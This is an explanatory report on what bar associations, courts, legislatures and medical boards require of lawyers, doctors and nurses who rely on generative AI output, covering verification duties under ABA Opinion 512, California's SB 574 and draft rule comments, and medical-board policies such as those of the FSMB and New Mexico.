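# What bar associations and medical boards require of professionals who rely on AI outputs

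## Who sets these rules, and what force do they have?

In the United States, lawyers, doctors and nurses need a state license to practice, and the state can revoke it. Since 2023, the bodies that license these professionals and the associations that advise them have published many documents about AI tools that draft court filings, clinical notes, advice and messages. Under most of them, a professional may use the tool but must carry out human review and answer for the result. Human review means reading an output and deciding whether to use, change or reject it before it takes effect. It includes verification, which means checking the output against an independent source such as the cited case or the patient's record.

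The documents vary widely in force. A lawyer can lose their license for breaking a conduct rule, but a bar association's report on AI is not binding, even when it is worded just as sternly.

### Four terms

Generative AI is software that uses patterns in large volumes of data to produce new text, images or other content in response to a request. According to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the software's outputs may be probabilistic, so the same request can produce different answers.

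A hallucination is plausible AI output with no basis in fact, such as a citation to a court case that does not exist. It can happen because the software composes likely text and does not necessarily look anything up. A report to the State Bar's trustees, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), also counts a misstated ruling as a hallucination. That kind is harder to catch because a quick search will show that the case exists.

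An AI agent uses other software to plan and carry out a series of steps without a human prompt for each one. Lawyers' professional bodies usually call this "agentic AI". The State Bar's examples include preparing discovery responses (the answers and documents that one side in a lawsuit owes the other) and handling client intake. An agent can finish such a task before anyone looks at the work.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists described it in studies of pilots long before generative AI existed. The State Bar of California warns of a similar problem, that people may trust generative AI more than they should because its replies sound so confident and human.

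### Who can discipline, and who can only advise

In most states the supreme court has final authority over lawyers. It adopts the conduct rules and decides the most serious discipline cases, while a state bar or a disciplinary office handles the daily work. The State Bar of California, a public corporation, licenses and regulates the state's lawyers and petitions the court when it wants a conduct rule changed. The court ruled on two such petitions in April 2026, according to the California Courts' *California Supreme Court Amends Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Discipline follows a similar path. In the case of the lawyer John Eastman, which did not involve AI, the State Bar Court recommended disbarment in March 2024 and its review department affirmed the findings in July 2025 before the supreme court disbarred him, according to the State Bar of California's *Attorney John Eastman Disbarred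 by the California Supreme Court*.

Some bar associations have no power to discipline lawyers. The New York State Bar Association, for example, is a voluntary membership body, and the state's appellate courts discipline lawyers there. The American Bar Association (ABA) is also voluntary. Its influence comes from its Model Rules, a template for lawyers' conduct rules that binds only where a state adopts it. Nearly every state has adopted some version.

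State medical boards license and discipline doctors, and state boards of nursing do the same for nurses. These boards draw their powers from statutes, so legislatures play a larger role in regulating medicine than they usually do in regulating law. The Federation of State Medical Boards is a national non-profit that represents the medical boards and cannot discipline a doctor itself. *FSMB Releases Recommendations on the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of AI* (2024) reports that delegates from the country's 70 medical and osteopathic boards adopted the federation's recommendations on AI. Two health lawyers, Amy Joseph and Jeremy Sherer, wrote on JD Supra that the recommendations are nonbinding but still a fair sign of how boards are thinking, since people from nine boards sat on the committee that produced them.

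The American Medical Association and the American Nurses Association are voluntary associations that write codes of ethics for their professions. Departing from the medical association's policy does not by itself put a doctor's license at risk, but a board or court may consult the association's code when deciding what proper practice is.

### The documents, from most to least binding

Statutes rank highest among these rules. California's SB 574, which became law on September 30, 2026, prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, according to the bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) cites the law firm Holland & Knight for the view that California will be one of the first states to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI explicitly. Even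 so, state supreme courts claim an inherent power over the legal profession, and some have set aside statutes that intruded on it.

A court rule governs people who file papers in that court, including those without a lawyer. One example is New York's Part 161, in force since June 1, 2026, which the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added to the state's court rules. Part 161 itself only sets a policy that courts should allow AI in the preparation of papers so long as filers meet their existing duties. The instruction to "carefully review" each paper for invented material is in a model rule in an appendix. *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), a notice on the New York State Bar Association's website, presents careful review as a requirement of the new rule, but also explains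 that individual judges may adopt the model rule, write their own or add nothing. Even if a judge adds nothing, older law treats anyone who signs a court paper in New York as certifying that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument.

Conduct rules apply to all of a lawyer's work, in or out of court. Under rule 1.0 of the State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, the rules bind every lawyer and a willful violation is a ground for discipline, though a violation does not by itself entitle a client to damages. Rule 1.1, the duty of competence, matters most for AI, and the State Bar applies it both to choosing a tool and to reviewing its output.

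Official comments explain the rules they accompany. The North Dakota Courts use a common formula, that comments guide interpretation but the text of each rule is authoritative. In California, comments cannot be the basis for discipline. That limit would apply to the state's draft comments on AI, which would attach to six of its rules.

A formal ethics opinion is a bar committee's published reading of how existing conduct rules apply to a question. The best-known one on AI is the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which WashU Law's *Legal Ethics* describes as the association's first formal ethics guidance on generative AI. Such opinions are usually advisory, but they still have some influence. California courts often cite the state's opinions, according to the State Bar of California's *Ethics Opinions* page, although they don't have to follow them. Minnesota's supreme court treats the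 state board's opinions as interpretations that guide lawyers but don't bind the court, according to FindLaw's *The Legal Force and Effect of Opinions Issued by the State Board*. When the ABA's opinion came out, Minnesota's director of lawyer discipline recommended it to anyone with even a minor interest in the subject (Humiston (2024), in *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*). A lawyer who ignores an opinion the disciplinary office recommends will find it hard to argue later that the duty was unclear.

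Practical guidance is even less formal and quicker to replace. In May 2026, the State Bar of California's trustees approved a new version to replace the one from 2023. *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)*, Internet For Lawyers' running list of state documents, still quotes the State Bar's request that lawyers read the 2023 version as "guiding principles rather than as 'best practices'".

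Association policy has the least force. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but no lawyer faces discipline merely for departing from them. Likewise, no physician faces discipline merely for departing from the AI report of the medical boards' federation.

The least binding documents in this ranking tend to be the most detailed. A duty of competence takes only a sentence or two to state, so a professional who wants to know what it means for a particular tool has to read guidance and association papers. These documents often use the word "must", but in California, a lawyer who ignores a "must" in the guidance can be disciplined only under the conduct rule or statute that the guidance interprets.

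### Why most bodies applied old duties

Most of these documents create no new duty. Lawyers owe competence, confidentiality and honesty toward a court whatever tool they use, so a brief that cites an invented case breaks the same rule whether a chatbot or an associate produced the citation. The New York courts reasoned in Part 161 that a filer's duties apply to every submission, with or without AI. A New York State Bar Association task force had concluded in April 2024 that the profession did not immediately need new ethics rules, according to Internet For Lawyers.

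Guidance was also faster to issue than rules. In May 2023 the chair of the State Bar of California's trustees asked its ethics committee for recommendations by that November. A State Bar of California memo lists practical guidance, an advisory opinion and rule changes among the options. The committee produced guidance on time. The supreme court would have had to adopt any rule change, and the technology would have changed by then. The Federation of State Medical Boards made a related argument for doctors. In Joseph and Sherer's summary, the federation advised boards not to try to regulate particular applications of AI while the technology is changing so fast, and warned them about "over-regulation and regulatory overreach".

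Some lawyers and legislators want new rules for AI. In August 2026 a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national AI framework inside the Model Rules, as reported in Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. By then, California legislators had moved toward a statute. *SB 574* (2026), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites "a steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on faulty AI output. Those cases show poor compliance more clearly than a gap in the rules, because existing duties already covered careless filing. The argument for new rules is probably stronger for AI agents, since the older rules were written for work in which a person takes each step.

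### The California Supreme Court asks for more

The clearest case of a court pressing a regulator to go further is a letter of August 22, 2025, from the California Supreme Court's clerk and executive officer, Jorge Navarrete, to the State Bar's interim executive director (Navarrete (2025), in *Comments for the Rules of Professional Conduct*). The court wanted lawyers across the state to know the 2023 guidance, and it directed the State Bar to consider moving the guiding principles into the comments to the conduct rules. It also directed the State Bar to consider adding guidance on newer developments such as agentic AI, which it defined as programs that plan and execute tasks toward a goal with little or no human intervention.

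The court's request was modest in legal terms, because it asked the State Bar only to consider changes, and only to comments, which cannot support discipline on their own. The State Bar responded with new practical guidance, draft comments and some education, including an email to all licensees in March 2026. It put its new section on agentic AI in the guidance. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* objected that the term appeared nowhere in the draft comments, although the court had singled it out. Mohebbi and Brewer defended the approach. They argued that reminders of existing duties are enough until generative AI raises issues that the current rules do not adequately address, and said the committee accepts that the rules themselves may then need to be amended.

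### From 2023 to December 2026

In both California and New York, advice came first and binding text on AI followed in 2026.

- 2023: Judges dealt with the first widely reported fake citations from AI tools. The State Bar of California published its guidance in November.
- January to April 2024: Florida, Kentucky and the District of Columbia issued ethics opinions, New Jersey's courts issued preliminary guidelines, and the medical boards' federation adopted its report.
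- July 29, 2024: The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512. North Carolina followed with its own opinion late in the year, and Texas did so in early 2025.
- August 22, 2025: The California Supreme Court sent its letter.
- March 2026: California's ethics committee released its first draft comments, and New York's chief administrative judge signed the order creating Part 161.
- May 2026: California's trustees approved the new practical guidance.
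- June 2026: Part 161 took effect in New York, and California's committee approved revised comments for a second round of consultation, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- September 30, 2026: SB 574 became law.
- October 31, 2026: The New York State Bar Association approved its guidelines.
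- December 2026: California's proposed amendments were out for comment again, with a deadline of January 12, 2027, on the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page. The statute will therefore be in force before the comments that the court asked about in 2025 are final.

### England, Canada and Australia

England separates regulation from representation. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, the Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates solicitors and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, while the Legal Services Board supervises both regulators. The Law Society and the Bar Council represent the lawyers. The General Medical Council and the Nursing and Midwifery Council each cover the whole United Kingdom, so a standard from either applies to every doctor or nurse there. An American federation has to persuade dozens of boards to adopt a standard to get the same result.

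Canada is more like the United States, because its provinces and territories regulate the professions. But a Canadian law society usually both writes the binding code of conduct and disciplines lawyers under it, with a national federation supplying a model code. Colleges of physicians and of nurses have the equivalent role in health care.

In Australia, national boards regulate doctors and nurses under a single registration scheme, though New South Wales and Queensland have their own arrangements for complaints. The states and territories regulate lawyers, and New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia share a uniform law.

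## How much of an AI tool's output must a lawyer check?

A lawyer must check every citation in a court filing. For other work, such as a client memo or a contract summary, American ethics bodies have not settled on one standard. The ABA lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. California's ethics committee proposed in March 2026 that lawyers verify any output, then dropped that wording in June. From January 1, 2027, a California statute will require "reasonable steps" to verify what generative AI produces.

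### The ABA's standard

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applies Model Rule 1.1, which requires lawyers to bring to each matter the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation it reasonably needs. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what their particular AI tool can and cannot do, though they don't have to become experts. They must also give the tool's output "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", and relying on it without that review could violate the rule.

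The appropriate amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (GAI is the ABA's abbreviation for generative AI). This passage appears in *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) by Midpage, a company that sells AI research software to law firms.

How much checking is needed depends on the task. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for questions to put to a witness, a poor suggestion does little harm, because the lawyer considers each question before asking it. If the lawyer asks for a summary of a lease and never reads the lease, a mistake in the summary becomes a mistake in the advice.

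The opinion's main example is a lawyer who has many long contracts to summarize. The lawyer can first test the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the tool's summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read all the other contracts.

Less checking may also be enough when the tool was built specifically for legal practice or does a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The opinion groups these two cases together, but the reasons behind them differ. Generating ideas is low-risk because a lawyer tests the ideas before acting on them. Legal research tools are allowed less checking because lawyers expect them to be accurate, and that expectation could be wrong.

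A lawyer can start from an AI draft or analysis but cannot leave professional judgment to the tool, no matter how much it has been tested. The opinion gives advising a client and negotiating a claim as examples of work that requires this judgment.

The committee did not say how large the test should be, what error rate is acceptable or how long the results stay valid. *Generative AI and the Duty of Competence Conundrum* (2025), by Holland & Knight lawyers Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares, calls the ABA's work enormously helpful but says the extent of the required review is an open question.

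### What a clean test can show

Simple arithmetic shows how much assurance the contract example gives. The numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose a law firm picks 60 contracts at random, checks each AI summary against its contract and finds no mistakes. It then lets the tool summarize 1,000 more contracts of the same kind without checking them.

If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance that all 60 summaries are right is (1 − *p*)^60. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 0.049. The firm's perfect result is therefore compatible with an error rate as high as 4.9%, which would mean about 49 wrong summaries in the next 1,000.

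A tool that gets 2% of summaries wrong would pass this test about 30% of the time, since 0.98^60 is roughly 0.30. The firm would then have around 20 wrong summaries in its files even though the tool had passed. A tool with a 1% error rate would pass more often than not.

A larger sample can lower the upper bound, but the firm would need 149 correct summaries in a row to bring it below 2%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

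These figures also assume that the person checking notices every mistake. If reviewers catch only four mistakes in five, a sample of 60 in which they find none is compatible with a true error rate of about 6.1%. The figures further assume that later contracts resemble the tested ones and that the vendor has not changed the software since the test. A test on short leases, for example, would be poor evidence about long supply agreements.

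Sampling is still good at exposing a bad tool. Software that gets one summary in ten wrong would have about a 0.2% chance of producing a sample of 60 with no errors. Whether such a sample amounts to "appropriate" verification depends on how much harm a missed mistake would do. If the firm wants a rough picture of a company's suppliers, 20 wrong summaries in 1,000 may be tolerable. If it is looking for clauses that let a supplier end the contract when the company is sold, one missed clause could spoil the deal, and the firm would do better to look for that clause in every contract itself.

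### Papers filed in court

Opinion 512 is stricter about anything that goes to a court. Before filing, a lawyer must review the AI output, including its analysis and citations, and correct errors such as misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and failure to cite controlling authority (the decisions or statutes that bind the court). The opinion includes no allowance for sampling here, unlike in the contract example.

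The ABA's rule on candor, Model Rule 3.3, prohibits *knowingly* making a false statement to a court. It also requires lawyers to correct a false statement of material fact or law after learning of it, so a lawyer who unknowingly cites an invented case must still correct the error. The opinion adds that even an unintentional misstatement can involve misrepresentation under another rule, 8.4(c).

Courts also have their own rules on filings, which they can enforce with sanctions. In federal court, Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts before signing a filing. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, because they cannot otherwise make sure their arguments are sound. A California appeals court wrote in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) that no paper filed in any court should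 contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified", whether the citation came from AI or any other source. Midpage quotes both decisions.

To verify a citation, a lawyer finds the case in a reliable database, reads the relevant part, compares any quotation with the original, considers whether the case supports the point, and checks that no later decision has overruled it. A quick search would cover only the first step.

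Even a lawyer who does all of this may miss a case that the tool left out. There is no citation to look up, so finding the case takes separate research. For this reason, the ABA's mention of controlling authority is probably the hardest part of its standard to satisfy. *Duty of Competence & Generative AI* (Conley, 2025) makes the broader point that verification requires human legal reasoning and judgment as well as a check for hallucinations.

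Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer who wrote to the State Bar of California in a personal capacity, gives examples of how AI output can create risk even when the text is accurate (Morris (2026), *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*; COPRAC is the State Bar's ethics committee). A tool may leave out a record that decides the case or base a recommendation on incomplete sources, and a lawyer may adopt a reasonable-looking answer without understanding its assumptions.

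### California's draft comments

California's committee first proposed a much broader rule. Its March 2026 draft of a new comment to rule 1.1, the duty of competence, covered technology in general, including AI. The draft would have required lawyers to independently check "any output generated by the technology" and apply professional judgment to it, according to the State Bar of California. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) also describes the draft as covering every output. The firm with 1,000 contracts would have had to check all 1,000 summaries, however well the tool had done in testing.

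After the first round of public comments, the committee rewrote the passage. Under the June version, a competent lawyer would apply professional judgment to "all aspects" of using technology, from what the lawyer enters to what the tool produces. The duty to verify now applies specifically to legal authority. A lawyer who cites a case to a client or another party must verify that it exists and that the citation is accurate. For citations made to a court, the comment refers to the duty of candor.

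The new wording now also covers what the lawyer puts into the tool, so it would apply to a badly framed question or an incomplete set of documents. But it no longer tells lawyers to verify every output. A lawyer could use professional judgment to decide that checking a sample is enough for a batch of routine summaries, which brings California close to the ABA's position on work that contains no citations.

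The committee did not change its March draft of the comment to rule 3.3, on candor. Before submitting a paper, lawyers would have to verify the accuracy and existence of cited authorities and ensure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". A lawyer probably could not rule out misstatement or missing context without reading the relevant part of the case.

*California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, a post on the blog Indisputably, argues that the draft comments create no new duties and only spell out what conduct rules in most jurisdictions already imply. That seems right for citations but is less convincing for the March wording on "any output", which went further than the ABA had in applying a very similar duty.

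Either version would also have less practical effect than the word "must" suggests. California cannot discipline a lawyer solely for violating a comment to its rules, and rule 1.1 itself prohibits only incompetence that is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A lawyer who failed to check one summary through ordinary carelessness would probably not violate the rule, though the client might still have a malpractice claim.

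None of this is final. Comments on the June version closed on August 6, 2026, and the State Bar of California has since opened another comment period, which runs until January 12, 2027.

### California's statute

While the committee was redrafting, the legislature passed SB 574. Both chambers approved it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. The law sets one standard for AI output in general and a stricter one for citations in court papers.

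The general standard is in a new section 6068.1 of the state's Business and Professions Code. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a bill-tracking website, a lawyer who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of its outputs, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct any erroneous or hallucinated output in material the lawyer uses. The section does not define reasonable steps, so a firm that had carefully tested its tool on a sample of contracts could argue that it had taken them, much as it could under Opinion 512.

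Unlike California's competence rule (rule 1.1), the section does not excuse a single act of ordinary carelessness, so a lawyer could violate the statute without violating the rule. The section also preserves the existing duty of reasonable competence and diligence, so a lawyer cannot treat the statutory steps as a complete defense.

The stricter standard is an addition to section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which governs the signing of court papers. From January, no paper filed in any court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". The rule applies wherever the lawyer found the citation. A court can sanction a violation, but the filer normally has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper first.

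The clause closely follows the sentence from *Noland*, with a significant difference. An earlier version of the bill required the attorney to have personally "read and verified" each citation. *SB 574 Advances*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, tracks a late amendment that removed "read and" from the final text. The amendment also changed "the attorney" to "an attorney", so where several lawyers are responsible for a brief, one of them can do the checking. Without the word "read", a lawyer might argue that running the brief through citation-checking software is enough. The word "personally" and the reasoning in *Noland* both weigh against that argument.

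The citation clause does not appear to cover a motion to make the other side hand over documents, because section 128.7 exempts discovery requests, responses, objections and motions. A lawyer who drafts such a motion with AI still has the general duty to take reasonable steps. The clause also covers only citations, so factual claims in a brief remain under the older test in section 128.7, which is whether, after a reasonable inquiry, they have evidentiary support or are likely to have it.

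SB 574 also prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, but it does not define delegation. The Governor of California's signing announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. The word "fully" does not appear in the section, but it fits the rest of the statute, which must allow some assistance, since it sets conditions for lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law". A lawyer who has a tool draft a brief, then checks and reworks it, probably complies. Morris proposed making this explicit in a comment to the conduct rules, under which assistance would not count as delegation if the lawyer keeps independent judgment over material legal decisions and approves material work before anyone uses it.

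Lawyers in California may soon have to work with all of these standards at once. Morris warned in August, before the bill passed, that the requirements for "all aspects", "reasonable steps" and personal review of citations are worded differently and may apply in different circumstances. The statute will also require lawyers to tell the court about AI use in every document they submit.

### Other states and England

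The Mississippi Bar's Opinion 267 repeats word for word the ABA's passage allowing less verification for legal tools and discrete tasks, according to an article in the National Law Review. In Opinion 705, issued in February 2025, the ethics committee for the State Bar of Texas told lawyers to verify the accuracy of AI-generated content and said they remain responsible for it. A committee set up by the Arizona Supreme Court told lawyers in its best practices to make sure their work is accurate and not to let generative AI replace their own judgment, according to Justia's *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*.

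The New York State Bar Association's guidelines of October 2026 cover competence in using AI tools (Guideline 1A), diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work (3A), and candor, accuracy and court submissions (8A). The ABA treats verification mainly as part of competence. Placing it under diligence is useful because a lawyer can understand that a tool makes mistakes and still not look for them. The guidelines also define "consequential use" and "material use", which suggests that the association, like the ABA, wants lawyers to take more care when the stakes are higher. Court papers are also subject to the state's new court rule, Part 161.

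In England, the Bar Council first published guidance on generative AI for barristers in January 2024. The guidance, which is not binding, advises them to verify what the software produces and warns that misleading a court by accident can still amount to incompetence or gross negligence.

The English High Court went further in June 2025. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, it held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, such as to advise a client or argue in court. This duty applies to all legal research done with AI, but only to legal research. California's June draft similarly requires lawyers to verify citations that go to clients and other parties as well as to courts.

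### Flexible or universal?

An article in the National Law Review criticizes the ABA's flexible standard. It quotes the passage about less verification for legal tools and flatly calls the guidance wrong, in both the ABA's version and Mississippi's.

The passage is open to at least two objections. First, a lawyer's experience with a tool is good evidence of its accuracy only if the lawyer has been checking its output. Someone who used a research tool 200 times, never looked up the cases and never heard a complaint has learned very little about its accuracy, but may sincerely feel entitled to trust it, and automation bias strengthens that feeling. Second, the phrase "designed specifically for the practice of law" describes the tool's intended market rather than its accuracy, and researchers have found errors in legal tools too.

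Flexibility is meant to help lawyers, but it also puts them at risk. They have to decide in advance how much checking is appropriate, while a disciplinary board or a court judges that decision after something has gone wrong, when a sample of 60 may look careless.

The argument against a universal standard is that nobody could meet it. Lawyers use software to sort very large numbers of documents in discovery, and American courts have accepted this since 2012. Lawyers commonly check a sample of the results, because reading every document would make the software pointless. The March draft covered technology in general, so if read strictly, it would have cast doubt on this settled practice.

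Morris similarly complains that "all aspects" in the June draft, read literally, could require lawyers to reconstruct technical operations they cannot inspect. But checking only the final product may be too little when an AI agent has chosen its own sources and taken many steps. Morris rejects both "verify every word" and "review only the final output" as rules for every situation.

Midpage objected to the draft comment on candor, which ends by mentioning authorities "generated or assisted by artificial intelligence". It worries that this wording could suggest that other citations need less care, and could discourage lawyers from using tools that retrieve real documents before they write and link each statement to its source. Midpage cites a randomized trial in which work produced with such a tool contained far fewer invented citations than work produced with a model that had no access to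 such documents. It proposed a comment that would apply to every citation, however the lawyer found it.

Midpage sells this kind of software, and its submission offers no evidence that wording in an ethics rule has changed what lawyers buy. The worry is also weak for citations, because *Noland* already requires California lawyers to read and verify every one, whether or not they use AI. It is more convincing for the March wording on "any output", because lawyers would have little reason to use a tool for summaries if they had to check every summary as thoroughly as they would without a test.

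Morris and Midpage both oppose filing citations that a lawyer has not checked, and Opinion 512 does not allow it. The remaining dispute is over the large body of work that contains few or no citations, such as contract summaries, chronologies and letters.

Morris would limit the duty to the "material" aspects of the technology's use and make review proportionate to risk. The lawyer would consider how important the task is, how independently the system acts and what it can access, whether its sources are traceable and reliable, whether anyone outside will rely on the result, and what an error would do. This is more useful than the ABA's reference to tool and task because it directs attention to the consequences of a mistake. It would also explain why the same clean sample might be enough for a supplier list but not for clauses that could prevent a sale. But like the ABA's test, it sets no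 minimum, so a lawyer who wanted to check very little could still call the task low-risk.

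## What must doctors and nurses do with an AI tool's output?

Doctors and nurses must apply their own judgment to an AI tool's output before they rely on it, and a clinician who signs an AI-drafted note is responsible for its contents. The professional bodies agree on this but differ on how closely a clinician must check the output. The World Medical Association wants a physician to review every output before it affects a patient's care. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) expects doctors to use judgment on any output but doesn't specify how much checking they must do, and the American College of Physicians would let software make a few simple, low-risk decisions alone. Nurses are also accountable for their work, but their employers usually choose the tools and sometimes limit a nurse's power to depart from a tool's output.

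### What a doctor must understand about a tool

FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) applies doctors' existing duties to AI. Under the report, doctors should understand a tool's design, training data and outputs well enough to assess its reliability and spot bias.

Suppose a developer trained a program for detecting skin cancer mostly on photographs of light skin. A doctor who knew only the program's average accuracy would miss this reason to trust it less when the patient has dark skin.

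Most doctors cannot discover these facts themselves, so they depend on what developers disclose. In November 2024, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, that lists what developers should disclose, including the tool's intended patients and setting, its known limits, the source and diversity of its training data, and evidence that clinical experts validated it. If a developer withholds this information, the AMA advises doctors to consider carefully whether to use the tool and warns that relying on it will probably increase their risk of liability.

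The federation's discussion of informed consent contains a more practical test. A doctor must be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently, and reading out a software-generated list of risks is not enough. A doctor who can't explain a recommendation without going back to the tool probably doesn't understand it well enough to act on it.

Clinicians can also fall short by ignoring AI. The federation warns that doctors who underestimate these tools may miss chances to improve their patients' care. The Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial Augmented Intelligence* (2024) recommends that clinicians become "tech-fluent" to keep pace with a rising standard of care, but also tells them to guard against complacency. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the same circumstances. The AMA expects that doctors who relied only on their own judgment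 may face questions about liability if using a certain tool becomes part of that standard.

### What a doctor must write down

The federation expects a doctor who follows a tool's recommendation to be ready to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects the recommendation should document the reason and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient comes to harm. Either way, the record must show how the doctor used the output.

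Suppose a tool suggests a common antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. If the doctor agrees, a line in the patient's notes connecting the choice to the symptoms, X-ray and allergy history would probably be enough. If the doctor chooses another drug because the patient once reacted badly to the first, the notes should mention that reaction. Writing only that the doctor "accepted the AI recommendation" would not explain why.

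A doctor who disagrees with the tool needs to write down a reason, but one who agrees only needs to have a reason. Disagreeing therefore takes longer and leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use later. On a busy day, that could lead a doctor to accept a doubtful suggestion, which automation bias already makes more likely.

The federation also wrote that a doctor's reason for disagreeing with the tool should generally be that its advice would not uphold the standard of care. Without the word "generally", this would be too narrow, because a condition often has two acceptable treatments and a patient may prefer the one the tool ranked second. A cautious doctor would record that preference.

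Some tools are "black boxes", too complex for people to trace how they reach a result. The federation doesn't want boards to prohibit them. It expects a doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool arrived at its output and to explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. Doctors can explain their decision, because the explanation depends on the patient's condition and the medical evidence. Interpreting the tool is harder. A doctor's account of how a neural network produced a risk score may be little more than a plausible guess, and a board would learn little from it.

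The report's broadest sentence makes failing to apply human judgment to "any output of AI" a violation of professional duty. This is as broad as California's abandoned March 2026 draft for lawyers but less demanding, because a doctor can apply judgment to an output by deciding that it is trivial or too unreliable to use, without comparing it with anything.

### Why a doctor answers for a tool the employer chose

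State medical boards have no direct power over the software doctors use, so if an AI recommendation harms a patient, a board can discipline only the doctor. The federation therefore holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm. Boards should scrutinize the doctor more when the risk to patients is greater, and that risk generally rises as a tool's function gets closer to the practice of medicine. A doctor would get little scrutiny for using scheduling software and much more for using a program that proposes diagnoses.

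The report does not exempt a doctor whose hospital supplied the tool. Oregon's board explicitly expects its licensees to have basic AI literacy "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice".

This rule makes sense because no licensed person would answer for the decision if a board excused doctors and nurses whose hospital supplied the AI tool. Doctors already answer for how they interpret a scan, even though the hospital bought the scanner.

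The main objection is that an employed doctor may be unable to turn the tool off, find out how often it is wrong or get extra time to check it. The federation partly accepts this. It asks hospitals, insurers and others who select decision-support tools to train doctors in using them, share performance reports and review the tools regularly. But a medical board can discipline only its licensees, so it can't make a hospital do any of this. In May 2026 the federation approved a separate report on how outside parties influence doctors' clinical judgment, including through restrictive employment arrangements, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence* (2026).

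The AMA's 2024 policy would move more of the burden to whoever requires the tool. If a mandate to use AI prevents people from reducing a risk, whoever issued the mandate would bear all the liability. The policy would also protect doctors from liability for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. These proposals concern who pays for harm, which the AMA's 2026 liability framework also addresses, and they don't bind licensing boards.

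### How New Mexico turned the advice into policy

The New Mexico Medical Board issued its first AI policy, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), on November 8, about seven months after the federation's report. Much of the policy's text is borrowed. The board took Oregon's sentences on literacy and complacency, including the statement that the duty applies regardless of who introduces the AI. It also took the federation's advice to understand a tool's design and training data, and the federation's principle that practitioners who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It left out the instructions to document why a doctor followed or rejected an AI tool's advice.

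In August 2025 the board replaced this short text with a longer policy for every licensee who uses AI in any clinical capacity. Under its six guidelines, AI may support a practitioner's judgment but must not replace it, and licensees remain legally and professionally responsible for care decisions that AI influences. They should understand the basics of the technology and be aware of its limits and biases. The other two guidelines cover telling patients about the use of AI and protecting their data.

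The New Mexico Medical Board also added a test for the tools themselves. A tool must meet at least one of three criteria:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorized it for medical use.
- It is decision-support software that helps a licensed practitioner and does not independently diagnose, treat or prevent disease.
- It clearly discloses its intended use, limitations, training data sources and known biases.

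An AI scribe, which records a medical visit and drafts the note, would probably have to qualify through disclosure, because scribes that only write notes generally have no FDA clearance and don't advise on decisions. The doctor would again depend on what the vendor chooses to disclose.

In its revised policy, the board warns of penalties from a letter of concern to revocation of a license. Their legal basis is the state's Medical Practice Act, under which a failure to understand or oversee AI properly "could constitute unprofessional or dishonorable conduct". The policy is a guide to how the board is likely to apply that statute.

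The board made the consequences clearer but lowered the standard of knowledge. In 2024 it told practitioners to be knowledgeable about a tool's design and training data, and in 2025 it asked for only a basic understanding. The lower standard is more realistic for a doctor in a small clinic, but it gives the board less to cite when a doctor has used a tool on the wrong patients. The revised policy still omits the federation's documentation duty, so a doctor in New Mexico who rejects a tool's advice has to look elsewhere to learn what to document.

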